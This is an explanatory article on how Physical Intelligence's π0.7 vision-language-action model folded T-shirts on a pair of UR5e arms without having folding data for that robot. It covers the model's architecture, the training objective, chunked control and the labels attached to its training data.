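# How the robot model π0.7 folded laundry on UR5e arms without folding data for that robot

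## What was shown, and on which robots

π0.7 is a neural network that controls robots. It takes in camera images and written instructions and puts out movements for a robot's arms and grippers. The US start-up Physical Intelligence announced it on 16 April 2026, and one of the results concerned laundry. With a pair of UR5e arms, an industrial model from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, the network folded T-shirts at a success rate of 80%, although the company had collected no folding data with those arms. The folding examples in its training data came from other robots, mostly a smaller and lighter one with two arms.

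Physical Intelligence described the result in a web announcement, *π0.7* (2026), and in a technical paper of the same name by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026). The 80% figure applies to T-shirts, in trials where π0.7 also received computer-generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Experienced human operators achieved a similar result when they steered the same arms through the same task for the first time. The pair of UR5e arms also folded towels. By late October 2026, Physical Intelligence had opened its latest models to outside developers but had not announced a named successor to π0.7.

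All the UR5e folding was done with two arms, a detail that short retellings of the result tend to get wrong. "UR5e" is the name of a single arm, and the company's own post that day referred to "a new robot (UR5e)", as reproduced in ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*. Ai and colleagues also tested a single UR5e on a different task, putting shirts into a grocery bag, which adds to the confusion. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* correctly reports a "bimanual" (two-armed) UR5e.

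π0.7's training data included recordings of the pair of UR5e arms doing other tasks. ForkLog's statement that the model could control "a new type of robot" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the robot was absent from the data. Physical Intelligence counts the pair among the most underrepresented embodiments in the training set. An embodiment is a robot's body, meaning its arms, grippers, cameras and their placement. For two other tests, placing a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic food containers, all the data came from the UR5e pair, and the company then tried those tasks on the smaller robot. *π0* (2024), the paper on the company's first general model, already lists "Bimanual UR5e" among seven robot configurations in that model's training data.

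π0.7's training data included plenty of folding and at least some work with the UR5e pair, but no examples of that pair folding. This combination was new in April 2026.

### How a robot learns from recordings

Researchers call a network of this kind a vision-language-action model, or VLA. They build it by adapting a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, to control robots. The vision-language model has some ability to pick out a sleeve in a picture or connect the words "fold the towel" with the towel on the table, but it has not learned how to move an arm.

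A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from recordings of robots at work. Each recording holds the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the motor commands at each moment. During training, the network receives the images, the joint angles and an instruction, and predicts the commands that came next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the recorded commands. VLAs usually predict a short run of future commands at once, called an action chunk. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new prediction based on newer images.

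Most of the useful recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot remotely. *ProgVLA* (2026) describes a simple version with two low-cost arms. A person moves one arm, the leader, by hand, and the other, the follower, copies it while the system records. Afterwards, the network drives the follower without the leader. The recording is specific to the follower because it contains that arm's joint angles and pictures of that arm reaching into the scene.

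This is also why recordings take a lot of labor to collect. Someone has to operate each robot for a long time on each task. For one folding system, *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) reports about 110 hours of demonstrations covering five T-shirts and three pairs of shorts, with around 200 recordings for each garment. *π0* reports that specialising a model to a single task takes from 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks to 100 hours or more for the most complex. π0.7 had no folding data from the UR5e pair.

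### The sense in which the task was unseen

"Zero-shot" usually means doing a task without any training examples of it. Here it means without any training examples of the task on this robot. This is a form of cross-embodiment transfer, which is using a skill learned from data on one robot body to act with another. The source robot is the one that supplied the data for a task, and the target robot is the one that has to perform it in the test. For folding, the target was the pair of UR5e arms. The source was mainly light, static robots with two arms, which Ai and colleagues say supplied most, but not all, of their folding data.

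π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier models at work, including recordings from the company's own tests. If those recordings had included an attempt to fold a shirt on the UR5e pair, π0.7 would have had an example to learn from, though perhaps a bad one. Ai and colleagues state that they excluded from the training data all autonomous recordings from tests meant to measure generalisation, including the tests in their paper. This supports the claim that π0.7 had no folding data for that robot.

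Indirect exposure to related skills is harder to rule out. The π0.7 paper acknowledges that, in a dataset this large, such skills may be present under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. For example, a recording of the two UR5e arms lifting a cloth out of the way would not count as folding data, but it would show their grippers closing on fabric. It is not known whether the dataset contains anything like that.

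The Decoder raised the same doubt about another π0.7 result, in which a robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence had searched its data for similar episodes and found two in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with material from DROID, an open collection of robot recordings. It described these as quite different from the test. But The Decoder found that the DROID video showed an arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is very nearly the task. The doubt is probably smaller for folding, because a company knows which of its robots it had people fold laundry with, whereas nobody can list every episode in which some object ends up in some drawer. Even so, the claim should be limited to there being no folding data from the UR5e pair, since it would be too strong to say that the network had never seen those arms touch cloth.

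### Why cloth is hard

Six numbers are enough to describe where a mug is, three for its position and three for the way it is turned. A shirt can't be described so briefly, because any part of it can bend, slide or bunch up relative to the rest. Much of it is also usually hidden under another layer. The July 2026 review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* identifies these properties as the distinctive difficulty of soft objects, and adds that the two arms have to act together while allowing for how the material moves. For example, the cloth twists if one gripper lifts a hem faster than the other.

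Mistakes also carry forward. A laundry-robot company that works with Physical Intelligence notes that even a slightly misplaced corner can affect the final fold. Networks that learn by imitation have a further problem, which Physical Intelligence has explained in connection with an earlier model. A small error, such as putting the gripper in slightly the wrong place, leaves the scene looking a little unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next error likely to be bigger. If the first fold of a shirt is crooked, for example, the edge that the grippers need for the next fold isn't where it was in the recordings, and they may close on one layer of fabric instead of two.

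Robots had been folding clothes for years before π0.7. In *SpeedFolding*, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) built a two-armed system that learned from 4,300 example actions. It folded randomly crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. *π0* reports near-perfect success on shirts that started out flat. By March 2026, *Realtime-VLA V2* called shirt folding "a classical benchmark" for VLAs. π0.7's 80% success rate is notable mainly because the company had not recorded any folding on the UR5e arms.

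In the UR5e trials, the shirt began flat on the table. The *iFlyBot-VLA* report treats flattened clothes as something earlier work had already dealt with, and describes crumpled or twisted ones as substantially more difficult because the robot first has to find the corners and spread the garment out. The UR5e trials therefore tested folding but not untangling, which is a large part of the work with real laundry.

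### The two robots side by side

Universal Robots' data sheet, *UR5e Technical specification* (2025), gives the measurements of a single UR5e arm. Ai and colleagues call the source robot "BiPi" and describe it as a static robot with two lightweight six-jointed arms, but they name no manufacturer and give no dimensions. *π0* mentions light arms from three makers (ARX, AgileX and Trossen) on the company's earlier two-armed robots. To give a sense of scale, the table uses the WidowX AI, a light research arm of the same general type, as a stand-in, with figures from Trossen Robotics' *Bimanual vs Single-Arm Robot Manipulation for AI Research*. The real source arm may be longer or shorter.

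| | Source robot for folding (light static pair) | Target robot (UR5e pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Joints per arm | 6 | 6 |
| Reach of one arm | No company figure; stand-in arm: 700 mm | 850 mm |
| Payload of one arm | No company figure; stand-in arm: 1.5 kg | 5 kg |
| Weight of one arm | "Lightweight"; no company figure | 20.7 kg with cable |
| Inertia | Lower | High |
| Gripper | Parallel-jaw | Parallel-jaw, from Robotiq; relatively imprecise |
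| Placement | Both arms at one edge of the table | Arms at the sides of the table |
| Cameras | One in front, one on each wrist | One in front, one on each wrist |
| Control rate | 50 commands per second (50 Hz) | 20 commands per second (20 Hz) |

The difference in payload hardly matters, since a T-shirt weighs far less than either arm's limit. The difference in weight matters much more because it affects inertia, the resistance of a body to speeding up, slowing down or changing direction. The inertia of a straight rod swinging about one end is proportional to its mass and to the square of its length. If both arms were such rods and weighed the same, the UR5e's longer reach (850 mm against the stand-in's 700 mm) would give it about 47% more inertia, and by all accounts it is also much heavier. Physical Intelligence says people find the pair hard to teleoperate because of this inertia and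 the imprecise grippers.

Ai and colleagues found the UR5e less suitable for very precise grasps, partly because of its gripper. Universal Robots' data sheet gives the arm's repeatability as ±0.03 mm, but repeatability measures how closely the arm returns to a position it has held before. That matters when a factory arm makes the same movement all day. It has little bearing on whether a person or a network can guide the arm to a fold of fabric in a new position. Ai and colleagues say that Robotiq made the gripper but don't name the model. A different laboratory's single-arm UR5e set-up, described in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), uses the Robotiq 2F-140, but nothing shows that Physical Intelligence uses the same one.

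Two arms mounted at one edge of a table both reach forward, roughly as a seated person's do, while arms mounted at the sides reach towards each other. *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025) describes a comparable side layout, with two arms of 880 mm reach on the opposite short edges of a 110 by 70 cm table. It uses this layout so that the arms share as much workspace as possible and are less likely to collide, though it concedes that the layout departs from the human one. Placement also causes a difference that the camera row does not show. Both robots send three images to the network, but in the front view of the UR5e pair the arms come in from different directions.

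The UR5e pair receives commands at 20 Hz, but the arms' own electronics can run at a different rate. *SAIL* (2025), for example, describes another laboratory's UR5 arms, which are teleoperated at 20 Hz while their controllers run at 125 Hz. At the lower command rate, a chunk of fifty steps covers two and a half seconds of movement on the UR5e pair, compared with one second on the light robot.

### Why the recorded joint angles would not work on the UR5e

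Playing back a good recording from the light robot on the UR5e pair would send the grippers to the wrong places, because the same joint angles put a longer arm's gripper somewhere else. The UR5e arms would still accept the recording and move, since the two robots have the same number of joints and use the same command format. In *π0*, both the UR5e pair and the light static pairs take 14 numbers at each step, six joint angles and one gripper setting for each arm.

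A simplified arm shows by how much. Seen from the side, let it consist of two straight segments of equal length L, an upper arm and a forearm, with the gripper at the end. The light arm gets segments of 350 mm, which add up to the stand-in's reach of 700 mm. The UR5e gets 425 mm each, for 850 mm. Suppose the light arm grasps the hem of a shirt with its upper arm pointing 30° above the horizontal and its forearm pointing 60° below it. Then

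- horizontal distance from shoulder to gripper = L × (cos 30° + cos 60°) = 1.366 L
- height of gripper relative to shoulder = L × (sin 30° − sin 60°) = −0.366 L

These two angles put the light arm's gripper 478 mm out from the shoulder and 128 mm below it, where the hem lies on the table. The same angles put the UR5e's gripper 581 mm out and 156 mm down. If the shoulders are equally high above the table, that position is about 10 cm past the hem and nearly 3 cm below the tabletop. Real arms differ in more than scale. Ai and colleagues describe the UR5e as having a different morphology, so its segments, joints and proportions don't match the light arm's, and the true error wouldn't follow a single ratio.

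Placement adds a different kind of error, because an arm at the left side of the table, facing the middle, is rotated a quarter turn from an arm at the near edge. The base angle that points the light arm's gripper straight across the table would point the UR5e's gripper sideways, towards the other arm. Playback would also be too slow, because at one command per control step, each recorded second would take two and a half seconds.

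Instead of copying joint angles, software can take the recorded position and orientation of the gripper and calculate the angles that bring the UR5e's gripper to the same pose. This would correct for differences in arm length and in where the arm stands, provided the UR5e can reach the pose. It would not correct for a shirt that lies a few centimetres to the left of where it lay in the recording, or that slips during the first fold. The light robot would fail for the same reason if it repeated one of its own recordings without adjusting to the shirt.

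The calculation would also copy the angle of the grasp, but the right angle depends on the arm. On the light robot, human operators often tilt the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. Ai and colleagues report that on the two UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically, which suits those arms better and differs from what the operators did in the folding data.

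## How one network drives different arms

On the pair of UR5e arms, π0.7 predicts new movements from new camera images about once a second and replaces the ones it had planned. A control cycle runs from a set of images to a movement of the joints, and it has the same parts on every robot that the network drives.

### One control cycle

The network receives three camera views from the UR5e pair and, on mobile robots, a fourth from the rear. Each view comes with up to six earlier frames, spaced one second apart. These can show, for example, that the robot has already folded a sleeve that is now hidden under the rest of the shirt. An image encoder turns the pictures into tokens, the lists of numbers that this type of network processes. It compresses each view and its earlier frames into as many tokens as a single image.

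The network also receives joint readings and a prompt. The prompt names the task and the current step, has labels for the desired speed and quality, and includes a tag that sets whether the network outputs joint commands or gripper commands. It can also include subgoal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

All of this enters the larger of the network's two parts, the backbone. It has about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and Ai and colleagues started it from Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. The smaller part, an action expert with 860 million parameters, produces the movements. It has 50 slots, one for each step of the action chunk. Each slot can use the backbone's results and information from the other 49 slots, which helps the early and late commands in a chunk fit together. The UR5e pair takes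 14 numbers per step, so each of its chunks contains 700 numbers.

Under joint control, most of these numbers are target angles. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller moves the joints towards them. It pushes a joint harder the further it is from its target, and eases off when the joint is approaching the target quickly. Because the network outputs target angles rather than motor forces, the controller can compensate for some of the difference in weight between a light arm and a UR5e. *π0.5* (2025), the paper on an earlier model in the series, describes the same arrangement, with no software to plan paths or check for collisions. If π0.7 also runs without such software, only the network's predictions keep the two UR5e arms from hitting each other as they fold the shirt.

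### The training objective

The goal of training is to make the recorded commands as probable as possible. Ai and colleagues write this as an objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

- maximise, over θ, the average of log πθ(A | O, C)

Here A is the recorded chunk of commands, O the recent observations (camera images and joint readings) and C the context (everything in the prompt). πθ(A | O, C) is the probability that the network, with parameters θ, assigns to that chunk given O and C. The average runs over the whole training set. The logarithm heavily penalizes the network for assigning a very low probability to something a robot did in the recordings.

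The formula does not distinguish between robots. A recording of the light robot folding a shirt and one of the UR5e pair packing a backpack count towards the same average, and training adjusts the same parameters for both. Cross-embodiment transfer depends on this sharing, but sharing alone doesn't guarantee it, because a large enough network could in principle learn separate behaviors for each robot.

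### From noise to a movement

The same situation often allows several good movements. Suppose half of the operators fold the left sleeve first and half the right, so one joint goes to +0.6 in half of the recordings and to −0.6 in the other half, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained to output the single number with the smallest average squared error would output 0, a movement that no operator made.

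Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and turning them into one of the plausible movements. Training works as follows. Take a recorded chunk A, draw a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and pick a number τ between 0 and 1. Blend the two:

- A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. The action expert receives the blend, the value of τ and the backbone's results, and predicts the direction v that leads from the noise to the recording. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

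- error = ‖v(A(τ), O, C, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

On the robot there is no recorded chunk. The expert starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves a fifth of the way, and repeats this until it has taken five steps:

- A(τ + 0.2) = A(τ) + 0.2 × v(A(τ), O, C, τ)

In the sleeve example, a network that had learned the case perfectly and started from a noise value of 0.50 would pass through 0.40, 0.31, 0.25 and 0.28 and finish at 0.60. The first steps move towards the average of the two options, because a blend that is mostly noise contains little information about which recording is in it. The last step goes almost all the way to the nearer option. Starting from −0.50, the network would finish at −0.60. The random starting value determines which of the two movements the robot makes, so the robot doesn't get stuck between them.

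The formulas in *π0* give the target direction as noise minus action, the opposite of the sign used above. The code in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses action minus noise, which is the sign that works when the steps run from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Ai and colleagues note that flow matching optimises an approximate lower bound on the probability in the training objective rather than calculating that probability exactly.

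The expert is small because it runs repeatedly in each cycle, once for every step from noise to movement, while the backbone processes the images only once. The π0 model took ten such steps. *π0* reports that together they took 27 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, less than the 32 milliseconds for a single pass through the larger part of the network.

### Keeping the expert's errors out of the backbone

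Networks learn from gradients, which give the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. In a network with two connected parts, an error at the end of the second part normally produces gradients in both. Here the action expert begins with random parameters, so the early gradients passing back through it to the backbone would carry little useful information and could overwrite some of what the backbone had learned from images and text.

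Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied the damage this does in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. In one example, a robot running π0 was told to put a spoon into a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. On a table-clearing task, π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their version to reach similar performance.

Their remedy, which π0.7 also uses, blocks the gradients at the boundary. The expert still uses the backbone's output, but its errors no longer change the backbone. The backbone then needs another way to learn about robots. When Driess and colleagues froze it, performance fell as low as 0%. They therefore gave it a separate training task, predicting the same recorded chunk as a sequence of discrete tokens. These tokens come from a compression method called FAST, which works a little like the compression of a digital photograph. It describes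 each joint's path as a sum of waves, rounds the numbers and stores the result as a short code. The backbone also learned language by predicting the next token, so this task disturbs it less.

The model uses the tokens only for training, because producing them one after another on a robot would be too slow. An earlier model that did this needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement. Training with both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation, but the model learns faster, which more than makes up for it.

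Keeping ordinary image and text data in the training mix can also protect the backbone. Driess and colleagues found that models trained this way could follow instructions well when the gradients weren't blocked. Even their best version ignored some instructions.

A well-preserved backbone probably helped with the folding result, because "fold the shirt" has to mean the same thing whether the picture shows heavy arms reaching in from the sides or light arms reaching forward. The link to transfer between robots is an inference, though, because Driess and colleagues tested new scenes and objects using robots and tasks they had data for.

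### How long a chunk lasts

The table converts the timing figures in the π0.7 paper to each robot's command rate.

| | Light static pair (50 Hz) | UR5e pair (20 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Whole chunk, 50 steps | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Part carried out, if 15 steps | 0.3 s | 0.75 s |
| Part carried out, if 25 steps | 0.5 s | 1.25 s |
| Fastest prediction, 38 ms | 1.9 steps | 0.8 steps |
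| Slowest prediction, 127 ms | 6.4 steps | 2.5 steps |
| Longest delay covered in training, 12 steps | 240 ms | 600 ms |

The prediction times are for a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The leanest version of π0.7 with three cameras takes 38 milliseconds. Past frames and subgoal images each add to this, bringing the total to 127 milliseconds in the worst case, so predictions in the UR5e folding runs that used subgoal images probably took closer to 127 milliseconds than to 38.

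Ai and colleagues don't say which robots carried out 15 steps of each chunk and which carried out 25. With π0, the company started a new prediction after 16 steps on the UR5e and after 25 on the 50 Hz robots. If it did roughly the same with π0.7, the UR5e pair carried out 15 steps of each chunk.

These timings limit how quickly the robot can respond to the cloth. If the shirt slips just after the cameras have supplied the images for a prediction, the robot keeps to its old plan until the next prediction has started and finished. With the slowest prediction, the UR5e pair would take 0.88 seconds to react with 15 steps and 1.38 seconds with 25, while the light robot would take 0.63 seconds with 25. A shirt lying flat on a table usually stays still for that long, but a hem may slide out of a gripper sooner.

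The command rate also changes what the network must output. If a gripper crosses the table at 30 centimetres per second, its successive target positions are 0.6 centimetres apart on the light robot and 1.5 centimetres apart on the UR5e pair. Physical Intelligence's own folding recordings all came from 50 Hz robots, so π0.7 had to combine the folding in those recordings with command spacing it could learn only from other UR5e tasks.

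### Joining one chunk to the next

A robot that stopped during every prediction would keep pausing as it moved. It can instead continue with the old chunk while the network computes the new one, but then the two may not fit together. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) illustrates this with an arm approaching an obstacle. The old chunk takes the arm over the obstacle, and the new one takes it underneath. If the arm switches halfway, it jerks from one path to the other. Averaging the two paths makes the change gentler but can steer the arm towards the obstacle. Two arms holding a shirt face a similar problem if the old chunk folds from the left and the new one from the right.

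With real-time chunking, the robot keeps carrying out the old chunk of commands while the network predicts a new one. If a prediction takes three steps, the robot will carry out three more commands from the old chunk in that time. The method therefore fixes the first three commands of the new chunk at those values and has the network fill in the rest to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. In a match-lighting task, a robot using this method completed the same movement 20% faster than one that paused between chunks.

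This first version steered the prediction with extra calculations at every step from noise to movement, which took time when little was available. Black, Ren and colleagues moved this work into training. For each training example, they draw a random delay of d steps. They set τ to 1 for the first d commands of the recorded chunk, which keeps them free of noise. They add noise to the later commands and count only the errors in those. The network learns to continue from whatever commands come first.

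They used π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, to compare both versions on making espresso and building a cardboard box. The average delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds, while success rates and speed stayed about the same. In simulation, the newer version did better when the delay was two steps or more and very slightly worse when it was shorter.

π0.7 uses the newer version, with delays of 0 to 12 steps in training. There is plenty of room for this in a chunk of 50. Even if the robot carries out 25 steps before a new prediction starts, the old chunk still holds another 25 to bridge the gap. On the UR5e pair, the slowest prediction takes up only about a fifth of the longest delay that training covered, compared with about half on the light robot. The lower command rate thus makes reactions slower but leaves more slack for computation.

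One drawback is that the newer version fixes only the commands that the robot is certain to carry out. The original also gave some weight to the rest of the old plan, which discouraged sudden changes of approach right after the fixed commands. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) proposes restoring this influence by adding a window of softer conditioning after the fixed commands.

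### Arms with different numbers of joints

The two robots in the folding test both need 14 numbers per step, but other robots in the company's data don't. A single UR5e needs 7, and a mobile robot also has to control its wheels. *π0* describes a way to fit them all into one network. Every list of joint readings and every command is long enough for the largest robot, which in π0 needed 18 numbers: 12 for the joints of two arms, 2 for the grippers, 3 for the mobile base and 1 for raising and lowering the torso. For smaller robots, the unused places hold zeros, four for the UR5e pair and eleven for the single UR5e. If a robot has fewer than three cameras, the network ignores the missing image slots.

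The order of the numbers is also fixed. According to *norm_stats.md*, a documentation page for the π0 models, the first six are the left arm's joint angles, the seventh is for its gripper, and the right arm's joints follow. The left arm's first joint therefore comes first in the list whether the arm is a light one or a UR5e, although the same angle can point the two arms in different directions.

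*π0.5* keeps the zeros and also rescales every number in each dataset so that the usual range of movement runs from −1 to 1. This keeps a joint with a wide range from dominating the training error. It also means that 0.5 can stand for different physical angles on different robots.

π0.7 very likely still uses zero-padding, since it builds directly on its predecessors, though Ai and colleagues do not spell this out. They state that the chunk has a fixed 50 steps and that a single linear projection (a multiplication by a table of learned numbers) feeds the joint readings into the backbone. Both details fit the earlier format.

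A shared format doesn't identify the robot that the network is controlling. The example prompt in the π0.7 paper gives a task, a step, performance labels and the control mode, but no robot name. If the prompts for the UR5e pair also left out the name, the network had to distinguish the robots by the camera images and joint readings. The images make this fairly easy because they show the grippers and the placement of the arms.

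### Joint angles or gripper positions

π0.7 learned to produce both joint commands and end-effector commands, which give the position and orientation of the gripper. For end-effector commands, separate software first works out the matching joint angles and passes them to the PD controller.

End-effector control seems better than joint control for moving a skill to another arm. The same joint angles can put the grippers of two different arms in different places, while a gripper position refers to the same point on the table for any arm that can reach it. A network trained on gripper positions would probably carry over more of what it learned from the light robot.

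Ai and colleagues compared the two on a range of cross-embodiment tasks and found no substantial difference, so they used joint control in their main transfer experiments, including the folding. The comparison used the company's earlier models, so it is indirect evidence about π0.7.

End-effector control might help less than expected for several reasons. If each arm measures positions from its own base, mounting the arms at the sides of the table rotates the coordinates by a quarter turn, so they no longer match between robots. Gripper commands learned from the light robot would also reproduce its tilted grasps, which suit the UR5e pair less well. Training on both kinds of command may also have helped the models learn how the two correspond, which would reduce the advantage of end-effector control.

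Still, under joint control the model must have learned separately which joint commands bring a UR5e's gripper to a given place in the camera image, because it can't have reused the light robot's joint angles. The obvious source is the recordings of the UR5e doing other tasks. When the UR5e pair puts a pouch into a backpack, for example, each recording links the view of the pouch to the commands that moved the gripper there. Reaching for a shirt's hem requires much the same link. The model could then have learned from the light robot's folding recordings which part of the shirt to grasp and where to move it.

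This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The clearest test would be to retrain π0.7 without any UR5e recordings and see whether it could still fold. Ai and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the model, leaving out the performance labels, the recordings of earlier models at work, or a fifth of the data, but they did not leave out the recordings from one particular robot.

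## The training data and the labels attached to it

The folding recordings from other robots and the UR5e recordings of other tasks were both part of a much larger mixture. Ai and colleagues list these sources:

- demonstrations in which people teleoperated many kinds of robot, static and mobile, with one arm or two, in laboratories, mock homes and real homes
- poor demonstrations, including failed attempts and successful ones with many mistakes
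- autonomous runs, in which an earlier model controlled the robot, often during a test of that model
- corrections that people made during such runs
- open datasets from other laboratories
- first-person video of people carrying out tasks
- web data, such as questions about pictures, exercises in locating objects, plain text and video captions

Developers of VLAs usually train only on good demonstrations. Physical Intelligence deliberately kept the failed and slow episodes too. In a poor folding episode, a sleeve may slip out of the gripper, so that the operator has to pick it up again. A network trained only on clean folds has no example of how to recover. The company had already made this point in *π0*.

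Some of the autonomous runs came from versions of the company's previous model that it had trained by reinforcement learning and named π\*0.6. In this training, a robot practises a task and the network becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Each version specialised in one task, such as folding laundry, making espresso or building a cardboard box. π0.7 learned from recordings of these specialists, so part of what it learned about folding came from other networks and not directly from people. Ai and colleagues found π0.7 about as reliable as the specialists and sometimes faster.

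### What is known about the amounts

Ai and colleagues do not state the size of the dataset, the share from each source, the hours of folding, or the hours recorded on the UR5e pair. They say that a large fraction of the data came from arms like those of the light static robot, and the company ranks the UR5e pair among its most underrepresented robot types.

The company disclosed more about the training data for its first general model. According to *π0*, that model trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The company's own recordings contained 903 million time steps, 88% of them from two-armed robots, and covered 68 broadly defined tasks. Open datasets made up 9.1% of the training mixture. π0.7 probably had more data, since the company had another year and a half to collect it.

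Laundry folding made up a disproportionate share of the π0 recordings. To balance the mixture, the company weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. Under this rule, if folding on a light robot had 100 times as many samples as backpack packing on the UR5e pair, it would count only about 7 times as much (100^0.43 ≈ 7.2). The company has not said whether π0.7 uses a similar rule. If it does, the UR5e pair had more influence on the network than one would expect from its hours alone.

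### How unlabelled mistakes get copied

A network that imitates recordings also imitates the mistakes in them. Ai and colleagues describe the result of mixing good and bad episodes without labels as a model that averages different ways of doing a task. With flow matching, this does not usually mean a movement halfway between a good grasp and a bad one. The network produces both kinds, roughly as often as they occur in the data. For two levels of quality, the probability it gives to a chunk of commands A, when it has only the observations O to go on, is

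- π(A | O) = p(good | O) × π(A | O, good) + p(poor | O) × π(A | O, poor)

Suppose 70% of the recordings show a clean grasp of the hem and 30% show a fumbled one. A network that has learned this data perfectly, but without labels, will fumble 30% of its grasps. If a shirt needs three folds, and each depends on one clean grasp, about 34% of shirts (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) will be folded without a fumble.

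The camera images can make this worse. Once a fold is crooked, the scene looks more like the poor recordings than the good ones. This raises p(poor | O), so the network becomes more likely to continue as a poor operator would.

Labels remove this mixture by identifying the kind of episode the network is learning from. If the prompt marks an episode as good, only the π(A | O, good) part applies. The network can still learn from poor episodes what a slipping sleeve looks like and how commands move the arms, but it learns to fumble only when the prompt marks the episode as poor.

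The labels could matter a good deal for the UR5e pair, because people find it hard to teleoperate and its recordings may well contain more mistakes than the light robot's. Without labels, a network might learn to associate heavy arms coming in from the sides with clumsy grasps, and repeat those grasps when it folds laundry.

The usual alternative is to discard the poor episodes, but it is hard to know which ones to discard. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), lower-quality demonstrations appeared to hurt performance on one task. In other experiments in the paper, a selection method called Cupid led to higher success rates than methods that favored high-quality demonstrations, even though the demonstrations it picked looked worse to people. Human judgements of quality are therefore an imperfect guide to which recordings help. π0.7 also depends on such judgements,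 but a misjudged episode stays in its training data under the wrong label, and the network can still learn something from it.

### The labels in the prompt

Ai and colleagues give a full example prompt for peeling vegetables. After the camera images and any subgoal images, it contains these text fields.

| Field | Value in the example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | The whole job |
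| Subtask | pick up the peeler | The current step |
| Speed | 8000 | Length of the whole episode, in time steps |
| Quality | 5 | Score for the whole episode, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot made a mistake in this segment |
| Control mode | joint | Joint angles, as opposed to gripper positions |

The episode metadata consists of speed, quality and mistake labels. The speed label is the recording's length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, so an episode of 1,900 steps is labeled 2000 and a higher number means a slower episode. People assign the other two labels by looking through the recordings, and Ai and colleagues call this annotation coarse. The mistake label applies to individual segments, so an episode can score well overall and still have a segment marked as a mistake, for example because the robot missed its first grasp.

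Speed and quality overlap, because episodes with fewer mistakes tend to be shorter. The way people record episodes can strengthen this link. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), which presents 3,718 labelled episodes from tests of seven robot models, warns of this in its own data. Successful runs end when the robot completes the task, while failed runs continue until an operator stops them, so a network can often recognise a failure from its length. If the same is true of the π0.7 recordings, a high number on the speed label would partly indicate failure as well as slowness. This would do little harm in use, since the company asks for short episodes anyway, but it would make it difficult to tell which label caused an improvement.

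During training, the company randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the network can work with an incomplete one. It drops all the metadata in 15% of examples and drops each of the three labels separately with 5% probability. If these draws are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three labels. The prompt always includes the control mode. Subgoal images appear in 25% of examples, and 30% of those lack the current step.

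### Asking for a good episode

When π0.7 runs on a robot, there is no finished episode to label, so the metadata instead describe the performance wanted. Ai and colleagues always set quality to 5 and mistake to false. They set speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, meaning that only 15% of the recorded episodes were shorter. They don't explain why they chose this percentile rather than the shortest length, but one plausible reason is that some of the shortest episodes ended early or had an unusually easy start.

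For dexterous tasks, they strengthen the request with a method called classifier-free guidance, which image generators also use. At each step from noise to movement, the network works out how to change the commands twice, once with the metadata in the prompt and once without. It then exaggerates the difference:

- guided direction = ∇ log π(A | O, C) + β × [∇ log π(A | O, C) − ∇ log π(A | O, C′)]

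C is the full prompt, and C′ is the prompt without the metadata. ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the commands to make them more probable. β sets the strength of the guidance, and Ai and colleagues use 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. Suppose the direction for one joint is +0.3 with the labels and +0.1 without them. The labels account for the difference of +0.2, so with β = 1.7 the guided direction is 0.3 + 1.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

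The term in square brackets is largest for commands that are much more common in good episodes than in the data as a whole. Guidance does not favor a movement that good and poor operators make equally often. It therefore mostly affects what distinguishes good folding from ordinary folding, perhaps the exact place where the gripper closes. Guidance also depends on the random omission of metadata during training, because the network would otherwise have no practice in predicting movements without it.

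Ai and colleagues class folding as a dexterous task, so they probably used guidance on the UR5e pair, but they do not report the value of β. They also did not measure whether a quality score of 5 has the same effect on a new combination of task and robot as on a familiar one. The training data included high scores for folding on other robots and presumably for other tasks on the UR5e pair, but none for folding on the UR5e pair.

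### Whose speed?

Another difficulty with the speed label is that it counts steps instead of seconds, so the same value means a longer time on the UR5e pair than on the light robot. In Ai and colleagues' example prompt for folding a shirt with the UR5e pair, the speed is 2000. Those 2,000 steps last 100 seconds on the UR5e pair, which receives 20 commands per second, but would last 40 seconds on the light robot, which receives 50.

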